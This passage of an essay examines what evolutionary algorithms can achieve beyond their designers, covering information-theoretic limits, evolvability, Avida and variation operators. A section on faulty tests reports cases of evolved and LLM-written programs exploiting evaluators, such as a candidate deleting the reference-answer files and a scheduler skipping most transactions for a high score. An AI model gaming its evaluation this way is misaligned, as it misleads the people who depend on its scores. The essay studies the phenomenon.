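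### Targets the programmer knows and answers nobody knows

Dembski's complaint is correct about the weasel program. Dawkins typed in the phrase, so the program could only return something he already had. He said himself that the example was misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant target. The program shows that cumulative selection is fast, but it cannot show that selection finds anything its designer doesn't know.

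Many evaluators can score candidate solutions without containing the best one. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, 20 towns allow about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips, so identifying the shortest takes about 56 bits of information. But the programmer needs only a table of distances to score any trip.

Dembski's critics make the same point about the Steiner tree problem, the problem of finding the shortest network that connects a set of points when extra junctions are allowed. In *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a forum discussion of the 2025 monograph, Roy recalls a critic of one genetic algorithm who insisted that it was only repeating what its programmer had put in, but who failed to find its solution himself even though he had the code. One man's failure is not strong evidence. Another contributor gives a better reason, which is that the adjustments Dembski's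 colleagues found in a Steiner program were the same for every set of points, whereas a hidden answer would have to change with the points.

Meester agrees with Häggström that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to biological evolution, but he thinks it should make people cautious about simulations of evolution. In one of his examples the target is the word YES, and a three-letter string gets 1 point for a correct first letter, 2 for the second and 4 for the third. The total shows which letters are right, so a search that keeps those and changes the rest soon finds the word. The search succeeds because the programmer fitted it and the scoring to each other. Meester says the same of Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. He concludes that such simulations cannot explain how complex features arise in nature, because natural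 selection has no programmer with a goal.

He is right that a simulation cannot show where nature's fitness landscapes come from. His conclusion matters less when the aim is to build something, because then nobody objects to the designer having a goal. He also writes as if rewarding an ability required knowing in advance how to achieve it. The YES program does need scoring fitted to one particular word, but a route-finding program needs only a landscape in which similar routes have similar lengths, which is true of almost any map.

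### The bound on a closed program

Algorithmic information theory gives a limit that doesn't depend on averaging. It defines the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program takes no input, the complexity of its output can exceed the program's own by at most a constant that depends only on the programming language. This is because the program already describes its output, so the shortest description can't be much longer than the program.

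An evolutionary algorithm with a pseudo-random number generator and a simulated evaluator is a closed program of this kind. Its final champion can be no more complex than the code, seed and stored data combined. Stopping the run at a chosen generation also requires specifying that generation, which adds only about 20 bits for the millionth.

The limit does not apply to a system that receives outside input. A physical source of randomness, such as a coin, can add a bit of complexity with every toss, although random bits are not useful until something selects among them. Measuring real hardware or playing games against people also brings in facts that the code does not determine. Devine's *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design* uses this branch of mathematics to dispute Dembski's claim that natural processes cannot increase information. A proof about closed systems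 cannot settle what happens on Earth, an open system that exchanges energy and matter with its surroundings.

Even a completely closed program can become more skilful than its author, because complexity is different from skill. A record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly very complex, but it cannot do anything. A program that plays perfect chess could be written in a few pages. From any position, it would list the legal moves, follow every continuation to the end of the game, and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. It would finish eventually, because the rules end games that go on too long without a capture or a pawn move.

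No computer could run that program from the opening position in any reasonable time, and no human can play as well as it would. Yet by this measure it is simpler than a modern chess program with millions of stored numerical weights. The theorem therefore allows a short evolutionary program to arrive at perfect chess, given enough time. The designer would lose to the perfect player for lack of computation, which the definition of complexity does not include.

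### How fast can selection gain information?

Selection might still take too long. In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay estimated how quickly selection can improve a population. He reasoned that an offspring either survives to reproduce or doesn't, so its fate conveys at most one bit of information. Similar individuals also tend to fail for similar reasons, so the population usually gains less than one bit per offspring.

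MacKay's model uses genomes of G bits and, like Mitchell's example, measures fitness by counting the ones. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. Without recombination, each child is a mutated copy of one parent. More mutation increases the variation among children, which helps selection, but once most bits are right, mutation also breaks more bits than it fixes on average. If a fraction f of the bits are already right, fitness rises by about 1/(8(f − 1/2)) bits per generation at the best possible mutation rate. The gain drops below one bit once f exceeds 5/8, and falls to about a quarter of a bit as f approaches 1.

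Recombination lets a child inherit different correct bits from each parent. The number of correct bits then varies among children by an amount proportional to √G, where G is the number of bits in the genome, and the average does not fall as it does with heavy mutation. If a fraction f of the bits are correct, keeping the fitter half of the children gains about 0.62 × √(f(1 − f)G) correct bits per generation. For a genome of a million bits, half of them correct, that is about 310 bits. Getting nearly all of them right takes a few thousand generations, compared with something like a million without recombination. This stays within the limit of one bit per offspring because MacKay assumes a population large enough to produce many offspring in each generation.

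These rates depend on each bit contributing to fitness separately. If some bits help only in particular combinations, recombination can break up those combinations, and the gain may be much smaller. In this model, recombination affects only the speed of improvement, because the fitness landscape is a single smooth hill and the final score is perfect either way.

### Chaitin's evolving programs

Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, wanted a model of evolution in which improvement never ends. In *Proving Darwin* (2012) he describes a single organism, a computer program that calculates a whole number and then stops. Its fitness is the size of that number. There is no largest possible fitness, because a longer program can always produce a larger number. The largest number that any program of N bits can produce, which Chaitin calls BB(N) after the "busy beaver"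 problem, grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

Chaitin's mutations are programs too. A random mutation takes the current organism as input and outputs a new one, which replaces the old organism if it calculates a larger number. A mutation K bits long has probability 2^−K, so simple changes are more common than elaborate ones. Chaitin compared three ways of reaching a fitness of about BB(N) by how many mutations the organism must try, ignoring constants.

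| How the mutations arrive | Mutations needed | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, with nothing inherited | about 2^N | about 10^30 |
| Random mutations that build on the last success | between N² and N³ | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| The best mutations in the best order | about N | about 100 |

Chaitin calls the last case intelligent design. Random evolution is slower, but in his model it is much closer in speed to intelligent design than to exhaustive search, because each organism inherits earlier improvements. In the proof, the organism stores an estimate of the probability that a random program halts, and successful mutations make that estimate more accurate one binary digit at a time.

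However, many mutated programs run forever. Turing proved that no program can identify all of them, so the process would eventually get stuck trying to compute the fitness of one that never stops. Chaitin assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will stop. The oracle also rejects every mutation that makes the stored estimate too high, so it supplies the information that the organism accumulates. A real experimenter could replace the oracle with a time limit and discard any program that exceeds it. The experiment would then be an ordinary computation, and its fitness could no longer grow as fast as BB(N).

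## What must the fitness measure be able to do?

Chaitin's oracle judged every mutation correctly, but real designers have to write their own evaluators. This raises a more serious objection than any of the theorems do. Selection can favour only what the evaluator rewards, and a designer seems able to reward only abilities she can recognise. Suppose a mediocre mathematician breeds problem-solving programs by marking their answers herself. The programs will get better at producing answers that look right to her, and they may stop improving once she can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one.

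For many problems, recognising a good answer takes far less ability than producing one, although the objection assumes it takes as much. One example is fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. To check a proposed packing, a computer makes sure that no circle crosses a side of the square and that the centres of each of the 325 pairs of circles are at least as far apart as the sum of their two radii. It then adds up all the radii. This takes a few milliseconds at most, and a patient schoolchild could do it with a calculator.

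Finding a good packing is much harder, because it requires choosing 78 numbers (two coordinates and a radius for each circle) that all constrain one another. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) used circle packing in *Evolution or Illusion?* as one of five tasks for comparing evolutionary searches in which a language model writes the variants. Single runs of 200 proposed programs averaged a total of 2.55 to 2.61, depending on the method. Forty runs of the best method, or 8,000 programs, reached 2.636. As with the travelling salesman's routes, the evaluator can compare two packings even though the best one isn't built into it.

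In games, too, checking a result is easier than finding good moves. Someone who cannot tell a good chess move from a bad one can still see who won, so a contest between candidates can reward play that no spectator understands.

This reply works only if there is a quick and reliable check. A forester who wants rules for keeping a wood healthy for a century would have to wait a hundred years for each full test. With other abilities, such as sound judgement in a new political situation, people may disagree about who showed them even after the event. Designers who lack a good check usually substitute something they can measure, and selection then improves the substitute.

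*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers, includes an example from geophysics. Marc Schoenauer tried to work out the arrangement of underground rocks from the echoes of controlled explosions. He scored each candidate arrangement by a standard geological criterion based on how the waves line up. The search found arrangements with very high scores, but they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them. The expert could see the problem at a glance, but the score did not include that knowledge. If no expert had been able to judge the results, the only evidence would have been the high scores, which were misleading.

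### Scores for wrong answers

The fitness measure must give some wrong answers better scores than others, because almost every candidate in a search is wrong. A measure that only identifies the right answer can be useless, even if it does so perfectly.

Researchers study this with a very simple evolutionary algorithm that has one parent and one offspring. It starts with a random string of n bits. At each trial it copies the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/n, and the copy replaces the parent unless its score is lower. If the score is the number of ones, the expected running time follows from a short calculation in *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024). Suppose s bits are still wrong. The chance that a mutation flips one particular wrong bit and leaves all the others alone is

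(1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

which is at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. With s wrong bits, the chance of an improvement is therefore at least s/(en), and the average wait for one is at most en/s trials. Adding up the waits as s falls from n to 1 gives at most en × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows like en ln n. For 100 bits, en ln n is about 1,250. A more exact formula, quoted in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), gives about 1,070.

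Now suppose the evaluator gives 1 to the string of 100 ones and 0 to everything else. Until the search finds that string, every copy has the same score as its parent, so the string changes at random. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) reports a 1999 result by Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer that the search takes about 1.58 × 2^n trials on average. For 100 bits that is about 2 × 10^30, or roughly 60 trillion years at a billion trials a second. Drawing each string at random would be faster, at about 1.3 × 10^30 trials, because 37 per cent of the search's mutations flip no bits and test the same string again.

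A score can also lead the search away from the best string. If it counts zeros instead of ones but still ranks the string of 100 ones highest, the search soon reaches 100 zeros. It can then improve only by flipping every bit at once, which has a probability of 1 in 100^100.

| Score | Average trials for 100 bits |
|---|---|
| Number of ones | about 1,070 |
| 1 for all ones, 0 for any other string | about 2 × 10^30 |
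| Number of zeros, except that all ones scores highest | about 10^200 |

The last figure is about as bad as possible, since this algorithm never needs more than n^n trials on average, however the strings are scored. All three evaluators rank the string of 100 ones first and differ only in how they score the other strings. Many practical measures resemble the first evaluator, including the length of a route and the total for a packing. A designer with only a pass-or-fail test can sometimes split it into many smaller tests and count the passes.

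### Which abilities earn partial credit

Counting ones works well because each correct bit raises the score by itself. The computer scientist Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, tried to establish in general which abilities selection can build up in a reasonable time. He calls such a target "evolvable". (More often, evolvability means the ability of a population to produce variants fitter than any it already contains.)

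In Valiant's model, an organism responds to n conditions, each either on or off, with a yes or a no. The conditions might be which proteins a cell is making, and the response whether to make one more. An ideal function f gives the best response to every combination of conditions, and the organism's actual rule is r. If yes is +1 and no is −1, the organism's fitness is

Perf(r) = Σ_x f(x) r(x) D(x)

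where D(x) is how often the combination x occurs. Each experience adds a point if the organism responds in the best way and subtracts one if it doesn't, so a perfect rule scores 1 and a rule that is right half the time scores 0.

In each generation, a limited number of mutants are scored on a limited sample of experiences. If any of them beat the parent by more than a set margin, one of those replaces it. Otherwise, the next parent is a candidate with about the same score. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets arbitrarily close to a perfect score, from any starting point and with high probability. The numbers of mutants, experiences and generations must also grow manageably with n, for example like n² or n³ but not like 2^n. The strictest condition is that experiences can affect evolution only through the total score, so mutations cannot depend on which experiences went badly.

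A conjunction is a rule of the form "yes if all of these conditions are on". Valiant proved that conjunctions are evolvable when every combination of conditions is equally common. For example, the best response might be yes only when x1, x2 and x3 are all on. Mutations can add a condition to the organism's rule, remove one, or swap one for another.

| The organism responds yes when | Score |
|---|---|
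| always | −0.75 |
| x4 is on | 0 |
| x1 and x4 are on | 0.5 |
| x1, x2 and x4 are on | 0.75 |
| x1, x2 and x3 are on | 1 |

The fourth condition is irrelevant to the right answer, but adding it helps at first because the organism then responds yes less often. The last step swaps this condition for x3.

Parity functions don't reward partial solutions in this way. Suppose the best response is yes when an odd number of x1, x2 and x3 are on. An organism that checks only whether an odd number of x1 and x2 are on uses two of the three relevant variables. It responds correctly whenever x3 is off and wrongly whenever x3 is on, so it scores 0, the same as an organism that checks three irrelevant conditions.

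Using other kinds of rule doesn't avoid the problem. With 100 conditions there are 2^100 parity functions, one for each set of conditions that might matter, and no two of them are correlated. A proof in Reyzin (2020), *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, shows that no rule can score 0.01 or more, or −0.01 or less, on more than about 20,000 of them. A typical test therefore rules out only those 20,000, leaving about 10^30. Valiant concluded that parity is not evolvable with any representation.

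A designer who can look at individual cases can easily solve the same problem. From each case she learns whether an odd number of the unknown conditions were on, which gives her a simple equation. With 100 possible conditions, a little over a hundred random cases are normally enough to identify the right ones by Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations. Selection on a total score cannot do this, because adding up the results discards the information she uses.

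Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that Valiant's evolvable classes are exactly those that a computer can learn from correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the learner proposes a rule and receives its score to within a set tolerance, without seeing any individual cases. One direction of the proof is easy, because a learner can imitate an evolving population by asking for the mutants' scores. For the other direction, Feldman showed that the learner only needs to ask whether a score is above or below some threshold. He then constructed an evolutionary algorithm that uses selection among mutants to answer those questions. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to targets that change over time.

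Feldman's theorem means that selection can, in principle, learn anything that any method can learn efficiently from scores alone. But his construction takes an existing learning method and builds it into the representation and the mutations. The person who devised that method would deserve most of the credit for the resulting evolutionary algorithm's success.

In *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated Valiant's process with up to 50 conditions and report that conjunctions evolved and parity functions did not. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it. They estimated each score from 1,000 cases and treated a gain of 0.01 as an improvement, although chance alone typically moves such a score by up to about 0.03. Valiant's proof would use a million cases for that margin. They also counted any score above 0.95 as a success. A conjunction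 of ten conditions is true in only one case in 1,024, so a rule that always answers "no" scores 0.998 and passes their test without containing any of the conditions.

### Avida and the rewards for simpler functions

Valiant suggested that natural evolution reaches complicated mechanisms in stages, with the environment and the results of earlier stages making each new target reachable. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested a similar idea of Darwin's in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used Avida, the system of self-copying programs that Meester criticised, to see whether a complex ability would evolve and whether its evolution depended on rewards for simpler ones.

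The complex ability was a logic function called EQU. It takes two 32-bit strings and outputs a third, with a one wherever the two match and a zero wherever they differ. Avida programs consist of 26 kinds of instruction, and only one of them, NAND, performs a logic operation. NAND gives a zero when both inputs are one and a one otherwise. EQU requires at least five NANDs, more than any other function of one or two inputs, plus other instructions to fetch, store and output the strings.

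Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions that could copy themselves but could not perform any logic function. Copying errors changed, inserted or deleted instructions. A program that performed one of nine logic functions received extra processing time, which let it copy itself faster. The simplest functions doubled its processing time, and the multiplier doubled for each further NAND that a function required, reaching 32 for EQU. A program received no reward for a function if even one bit of the output was wrong. The experiment ran for about 16,000 generations under three kinds of reward.

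| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tried more programs, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million for populations rewarded for all nine functions. Both numbers are tiny next to the 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions. For the EQU-only populations, the evaluator was like the one that gives 1 to a single string and 0 to all the others.

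Lenski and colleagues also traced every ancestor of the most common program at the end of one run. EQU first appeared at the 111th change in that line. Of those 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half, but when they reversed that change, EQU disappeared. The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. Selection for the simpler functions had therefore preserved many of the necessary instructions before EQU existed.

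The experiment shows how much a result can depend on rewards for intermediate steps. It doesn't show evolution exceeding its designers, because Lenski and colleagues could write a program for EQU by hand, in 19 instructions.

In *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*, the intelligent-design researchers Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2009) argue that these rewards supply the design. They call the rewards "stair steps", which guide the search from functions that need few NANDs to functions that need more, and count them as active information. They report that Avida performs worse without the stair steps, and that a simple evolutionary search with the same prior knowledge finds the target after executing far fewer instructions. In his master's thesis, *Studies of active information in search*, Ewert (2010) concludes more broadly that such searches work by using information specific to the problem,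 often inefficiently.

Lenski and colleagues had expected some readers to say they had "stacked the deck". They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful simpler functions, and that EQU never evolved without them in their own control. Both sides therefore agree that EQU depended on rewards for simpler functions. Ewert and colleagues are right that these rewards carry information about how to reach EQU, because somebody chose functions that are all built from NANDs and gave larger rewards to those that need more of them.

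But the designers chose only which outputs to reward, and mutation and selection had to find the instructions that produce them. The rewards also did not require a single sequence of intermediate functions. EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments that left one or two simpler functions unrewarded. When all nine functions were rewarded, each simpler function was missing from at least one of the 23 programs that immediately preceded EQU.

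The objection matters more for abilities that nobody has yet. Lenski and colleagues could choose suitable steps because they understood two-input logic completely. Someone trying to evolve an ability beyond her own may not know which simpler abilities lead to it, and a wrong guess may give her the evaluator that rewards zeros. She is much better off with a naturally graded measure, such as the length of a route, because she doesn't have to identify the steps herself.

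### High scores from faulty tests

Even a graded score may measure something other than what the designer wanted. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way evolutionary computation surprises its users. Their collection shows how this happens but not how often, because they chose the cases from 90 submissions for being striking.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they fell over. Falling from a height gave them a good average speed and took far fewer coordinated parts than walking. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before the timing began.

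A test may also leave out something that any person would take for granted. The program GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and scoring each version by how many tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. A human programmer would be unlikely to submit such a repair, so nobody had thought to test for it.

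Candidates that can affect the test cause worse trouble. In another experiment, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which was stored in files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran. The test then had nothing to compare against and gave every candidate a perfect score, though they were still obviously broken.

The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, wanted to study organisms whose rate of copying could not improve, so he tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The rates still rose, because he had used the same inputs in every test and organisms had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs. He then drew the test inputs at random, as in the normal environment. Organisms that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time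 then spread, because they often passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally stopped the improvement by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

Evolved systems can exploit a fault in the test without anything like an intention to cheat, because selection keeps whatever scores well. Small changes often lead to such a fault more easily than to the ability the designer had in mind, and a longer or larger search is more likely to find a fault.

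Oved and colleagues came across a recent example while comparing three methods on a task from a standard set of benchmarks. The task is to schedule three workloads of 100 database transactions each so that each workload finishes as early as possible, with shorter finishing times scoring higher. The evaluator checks that no transaction appears twice, but it doesn't check that they all appear. These were the best programs from forty runs of each method.

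| Method | Score | Transactions scheduled, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 |

AdaEvolve's program scored 21,277, about four times as high as any earlier result, by scheduling one transaction from each workload and ignoring the other 99. OpenEvolve's program is in some ways more worrying, because its score of 4,973 looks like ordinary progress to someone reading a table of results. It left out about 45 transactions from one workload and completed the other two, so it scored only 13 per cent higher than the program that did all the work.

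Only two of AdaEvolve's forty runs produced the extreme program. A researcher would have had a 5 per cent chance of seeing it in one run and about a 15 per cent chance in three. An evaluator that seems reliable in a small search may therefore fail in a larger one.

These results count against the view that a program can only return what its designer put in, since the designers did not know about the faults. They don't show that the candidates were better than the designers at the intended task. For example, a program that skips 99 per cent of its transactions is a worse scheduler than one a programmer could write in a few minutes.

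An evaluator also can't be repaired until somebody notices the fault. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, which William Punch carried out with a group of physicists. It used the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, and the next search found arrangements that scored extremely well but broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. They could reject both results because they knew things about carbon that were not in the model. People who evolve something they don't understand have less of this knowledge. The best substitute is a test that played no part in the selection, such as building the winning design and measuring it, because no candidate has survived by exploiting that test's faults.

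## What must variation supply?

Even a perfect evaluator can only choose among the candidates that the variation operator produces. For the best fitness to rise, some offspring must be fitter than the best candidate so far, and they must arise often enough for the search to find one. If one offspring in a million is an improvement, a search of a thousand trials has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one, while a search of ten million trials almost certainly will. As a rule of thumb, the probability that an offspring is an improvement, multiplied by the number of offspring the search can test, must be at least one.

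*The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming* (Altenberg, 1994) measures a genetic algorithm's performance by its population's evolvability, or ability to produce improvements. Evolvability usually declines as a search succeeds. For example, suppose a 100-bit string is scored by its number of ones, and each bit flips with probability 1/100 when the string is copied. About one copy in four is better than its parent when half the parent's bits are wrong, compared with one in 270 when only one bit is wrong.

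### Altenberg's analysis

For years, John Holland's schema theorem was the usual explanation of why genetic algorithms work. A schema is a pattern such as "begins with 11", and the theorem shows that patterns with above-average fitness gain copies if crossover seldom breaks them up. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, argued that the theorem has no implications for how well the search is going. For example, a population might already contain the only fit string, with all other possible strings equally poor. The patterns in that string spread as the theorem predicts, but recombining it with other strings mostly produces more poor ones.

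Altenberg asked instead what share of the next generation will exceed some level of fitness w. Using a theorem by George Price about selection, he split that share into parts:

share above w = R + B + C

R is the chance that a randomly drawn candidate exceeds w. B is how much higher that chance would be for the current parents' offspring if all the parents bred equally. C is the covariance between the parents' fitness and their offspring's advantage over random search, so it is positive when fitter parents tend to have a larger share of offspring above w.

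For example, suppose that 1 per cent of random candidates exceed w. Half of the parents also have 1 per cent of their offspring above w, and the other half have 5 per cent. If all parents had the same number of offspring, 3 per cent of the offspring would exceed w, so B is two percentage points. If the second group of parents are fitter and have three times as many offspring as the first, the share rises to 4 per cent, so C is one percentage point. If parents' fitness were unrelated to the share of their offspring above w, C would be zero and selection would add nothing.

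The algorithm outperforms random search at this level only if the sum of B and C is greater than zero. Altenberg concluded that the operator must contain some "knowledge" of the fitness function, explicitly or implicitly, and that this knowledge is the source of a genetic algorithm's power. The knowledge can be general to the kind of problem, for example that similar strings have similar fitness.

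Progress depends on the few best offspring, the upper tail of the distribution. Researchers often estimated an algorithm's performance from the correlation between the fitness of parents and offspring, but Altenberg constructed two cases in which this estimate fails. In the first, every offspring's fitness is exactly the average of its parents', so the correlation is perfect, but no offspring ever beats the best member of the first generation. In the second, all parents have offspring of the same average fitness, so the correlation is zero, but the offspring of fitter parents vary more in fitness, and a constant proportion of them beat their parents. If that proportion is one in a hundred, improvement can continue until the parents are about 15 times as fit as the average offspring. Altenberg conjectured that performance depends mainly on how quickly the chance of beating the parents falls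 as the parents get fitter.

### How the representation limits the result

A variation operator can produce only candidates that the representation can express. Suppose someone wants a formula for the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 but lets the search adjust only the two numbers in y = ax + b. Selection will find the best straight line, which is still wrong by at least 1/8 somewhere. If the candidates are formulas instead of pairs of numbers, x² is one of them. Wiener's checkers programs, which used a single set of weights, had the same problem in endgames.

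Good candidates may be much rarer in the larger space. Two ten-bit numbers give about a million candidates, while Ashby's equations of thirteen symbols number about 10^22. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026), Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues regard defining the search space, the set of valid changes to a program, as one of the main problems of genetic programming, because it takes expert knowledge and makes complex programs hard to evolve. Their system searches for the design and the numbers separately. A language model writes an algorithm and specifies which of its numbers are adjustable and within what range, and a standard optimiser then tunes them. Tuning keeps a promising algorithm from losing because of badly chosen numbers, but it cannot turn one algorithm into another. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction*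 (2026) similarly puts whole Python scripts into the genome, so that a mutation can replace one type of neural network with another.

A representation also determines which candidates are neighbours, and so do the mutations. Altenberg shows this with the function

21.5 + x₁ sin(4πx₁) + x₂ sin(20πx₂)

which has more than 500 peaks over the range he considers. A search that moves x₁ and x₂ by small amounts gets stuck on one of them. But the peaks come at regular intervals, so he added jumps of 1/2 in x₁ and 1/10 in x₂, which lead from one peak to the next, and most of the traps disappeared. He could get exactly the same effect by leaving the mutations alone and rewriting the variables as a whole number of steps plus a remainder. A local peak is therefore a property of the function and the operator together. Altenberg needed to know that the function was periodic, but he did not need to know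 where its highest peak was.

Designers usually fix the representation by hand before the run. *Evolving Better Representations through Selective Genome Growth* (Altenberg, 1994) describes a method that adds genes one at a time, draws each gene's effects at random, and keeps the gene only if it raises fitness when added. This lets selection shape part of the representation, although the designer still chooses the range of effects a new gene can have.

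### Crossing a valley

A search may also get stuck when every small change makes things worse. Theorists study this with a problem called Jump. The score rises with the number of ones until only k zeros remain, drops sharply for strings with fewer zeros, and is highest for the string of all ones. With 100 bits and k = 4, the search easily climbs to 96 ones, but strings with 97, 98 or 99 ones score so badly that selection rejects them. A mutation has to flip the four remaining zeros at once and leave everything else alone. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) gives the chance of this as

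(1 − 1/n)^(n−k) × n^(−k)

or about one in 260 million. Each additional bit in the jump makes it roughly a hundred times rarer. Raising the mutation rate to four flips per copy would cut the wait to about 20 million trials, but *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA* (2019) notes that for a fixed k the time still grows at least as fast as n^k.

Neutral mutations, which leave the score unchanged, can make the crossing easier. *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateaus* (Antipov and Doerr, 2018) analyses a version in which strings with 97 to 99 ones score the same as those with 96. The search can then cross the gap without losing score, but it has no guidance among the roughly four million strings that share that score. The paper's formula gives about 6.6 million trials, 40 times fewer than the valley requires, but the number still grows like n^k.

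Neutrality helps much more when the search has fewer neutral strings to wander through. Suppose the four bits can flip one at a time in a fixed order without affecting the score, and every other change is harmful. The search then moves back and forth along a path of five strings and reaches the end after about 2,700 trials on average.

| Between 96 ones and 100 ones | Average trials, using mutation only |
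|---|---|
| Each extra one raises the score | about 560 |
| A single neutral path | about 2,700 |
| Level ground in all directions | about 6.6 million |
| A valley | about 260 million |

Crossover can cross the valley in one step. Suppose two parents each have 96 ones and four zeros, with the zeros in different places. Uniform crossover takes each bit from one parent or the other at random. The parents differ in eight positions, and the child gets a one in all eight with probability (1/2)^8, or one in 256. If each parent has k zeros, the chance is 4^(−k), regardless of the string's length. But, as in Mitchell's example, crossover cannot put a one where both parents have a zero, and two identical parents produce only copies of themselves.

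The population therefore has to stay diverse, which is difficult because the descendants of one successful string tend to take over. In 2002, Jansen and Wegener gave the first proof that crossover speeds up solving Jump, but it required crossover to be so rare that mutation had time to spread the zeros out. In *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k* (2024), Opris, Lengler and Sudholt proved that a large enough population can stay nearly maximally diverse with much more frequent crossover if each pair of parents has several competing offspring. In *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026), Opris and Antipov showed that favouring the two most different strings as parents also helps. Mutation occasionally produces a more distant pair, and crossover then creates more pairs equally far apart, so the population keeps the added diversity.

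The table gives the main terms of these results, leaving out the constants.

| Method | Trials | n = 100, k = 4 | n = 1,000, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation only | n^k | 10^8 | 10^18 |
| Crossover with no special measures | n^(k−1) | 10^6 | 10^15 |
| Crossover favouring the most different parents | k × 4^k × n log n | 7 × 10^5 | 2 × 10^8 |
| Crossover with strong diversity measures | 4^k + n log n | about 900 | about 14,000 |

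The crossover figures are proven upper limits, and experiments suggest that ordinary crossover is much faster than its limit. Jump is also a favourable case for crossover. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that crossover generally reduces the diversity it depends on. That doesn't matter on Jump, where the successful crossover ends the search, but on a problem with several valleys in a row, the population would have to become diverse again after each one.

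Some kinds of diversity can also help without crossover. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) reviews results for a landscape with two equal hills, one leading to a string of all ones and the other to all zeros. A small population usually ends up entirely on one hill, and then needs about n^n trials to find the other peak, where n is the string length. Banning duplicate strings barely helps, because the population fills up with slightly different strings on the same hill. Letting each offspring replace only its own parent solves the problem, because one line of descent then cannot displace another. With ten lines, the chance of finding both peaks is at least 99.8 per cent.

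### Does variation have to be blind?

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all real gains in knowledge come from "blind variation and selective retention". By "blind" he meant that being right doesn't make a trial more likely to occur. Blind trials don't have to be random, so both Bigelow's systematic list and Ashby's random source would qualify. Campbell knew that people and animals take shortcuts, but he held that the knowledge behind each shortcut came from earlier blind trials.

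Designers can build what they already believe about good solutions into an evolutionary algorithm by biasing its mutations. This speeds up the search if they are right, but can slow it far more if they are wrong. Suppose a mutation picks one of 100 positions at random and writes a new bit there. If it writes ones and zeros equally often, it needs 200 trials on average to correct a single wrong bit. If it writes a one 99 times in 100, it needs about 101 trials when the right value is one and 10,000 when the right value is zero. The bias almost doubles the speed of correcting a bit to one, but makes correcting a bit to zero 50 times slower. Writing four particular zeros at once would take 50^4, or about six million, times as long as it would without the bias.

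The variants' probabilities must add up to one, so making some variants likelier makes others rarer. An operator that never writes a zero permanently excludes some good candidates, as the rules of Ashby's mediocre chess player did. An operator that makes unpromising variants rare but not impossible will eventually produce them, though perhaps not within the available trials. Bias is therefore safest when it reflects general facts about the problem, such as the regular spacing of Altenberg's peaks, rather than the designer's opinion of what a good answer looks like.

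### Language models as variation operators

A random edit to a program's code usually stops the program from running. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), by Joel Lehman and five co-authors, proposed using a language model as the mutation operator instead. Because the model has learned from large amounts of human-written code, it tends to suggest changes a programmer might make. Aït Aoudia and colleagues describe later systems that built on this idea: FunSearch confined the model to one function inside a fixed program, and AlphaEvolve let it change code across many files.

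In these systems a fixed procedure picks the parents, and the model writes one new candidate from them. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, gave the whole job of variation to a coding agent, a language model that can use software tools and work through many steps. If P is the collection of earlier programs with their scores, K a library of technical documents, and f the evaluator, the change is from

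new candidate = Generate(Sample(P))

to

new candidate = Agent(P, K, f).

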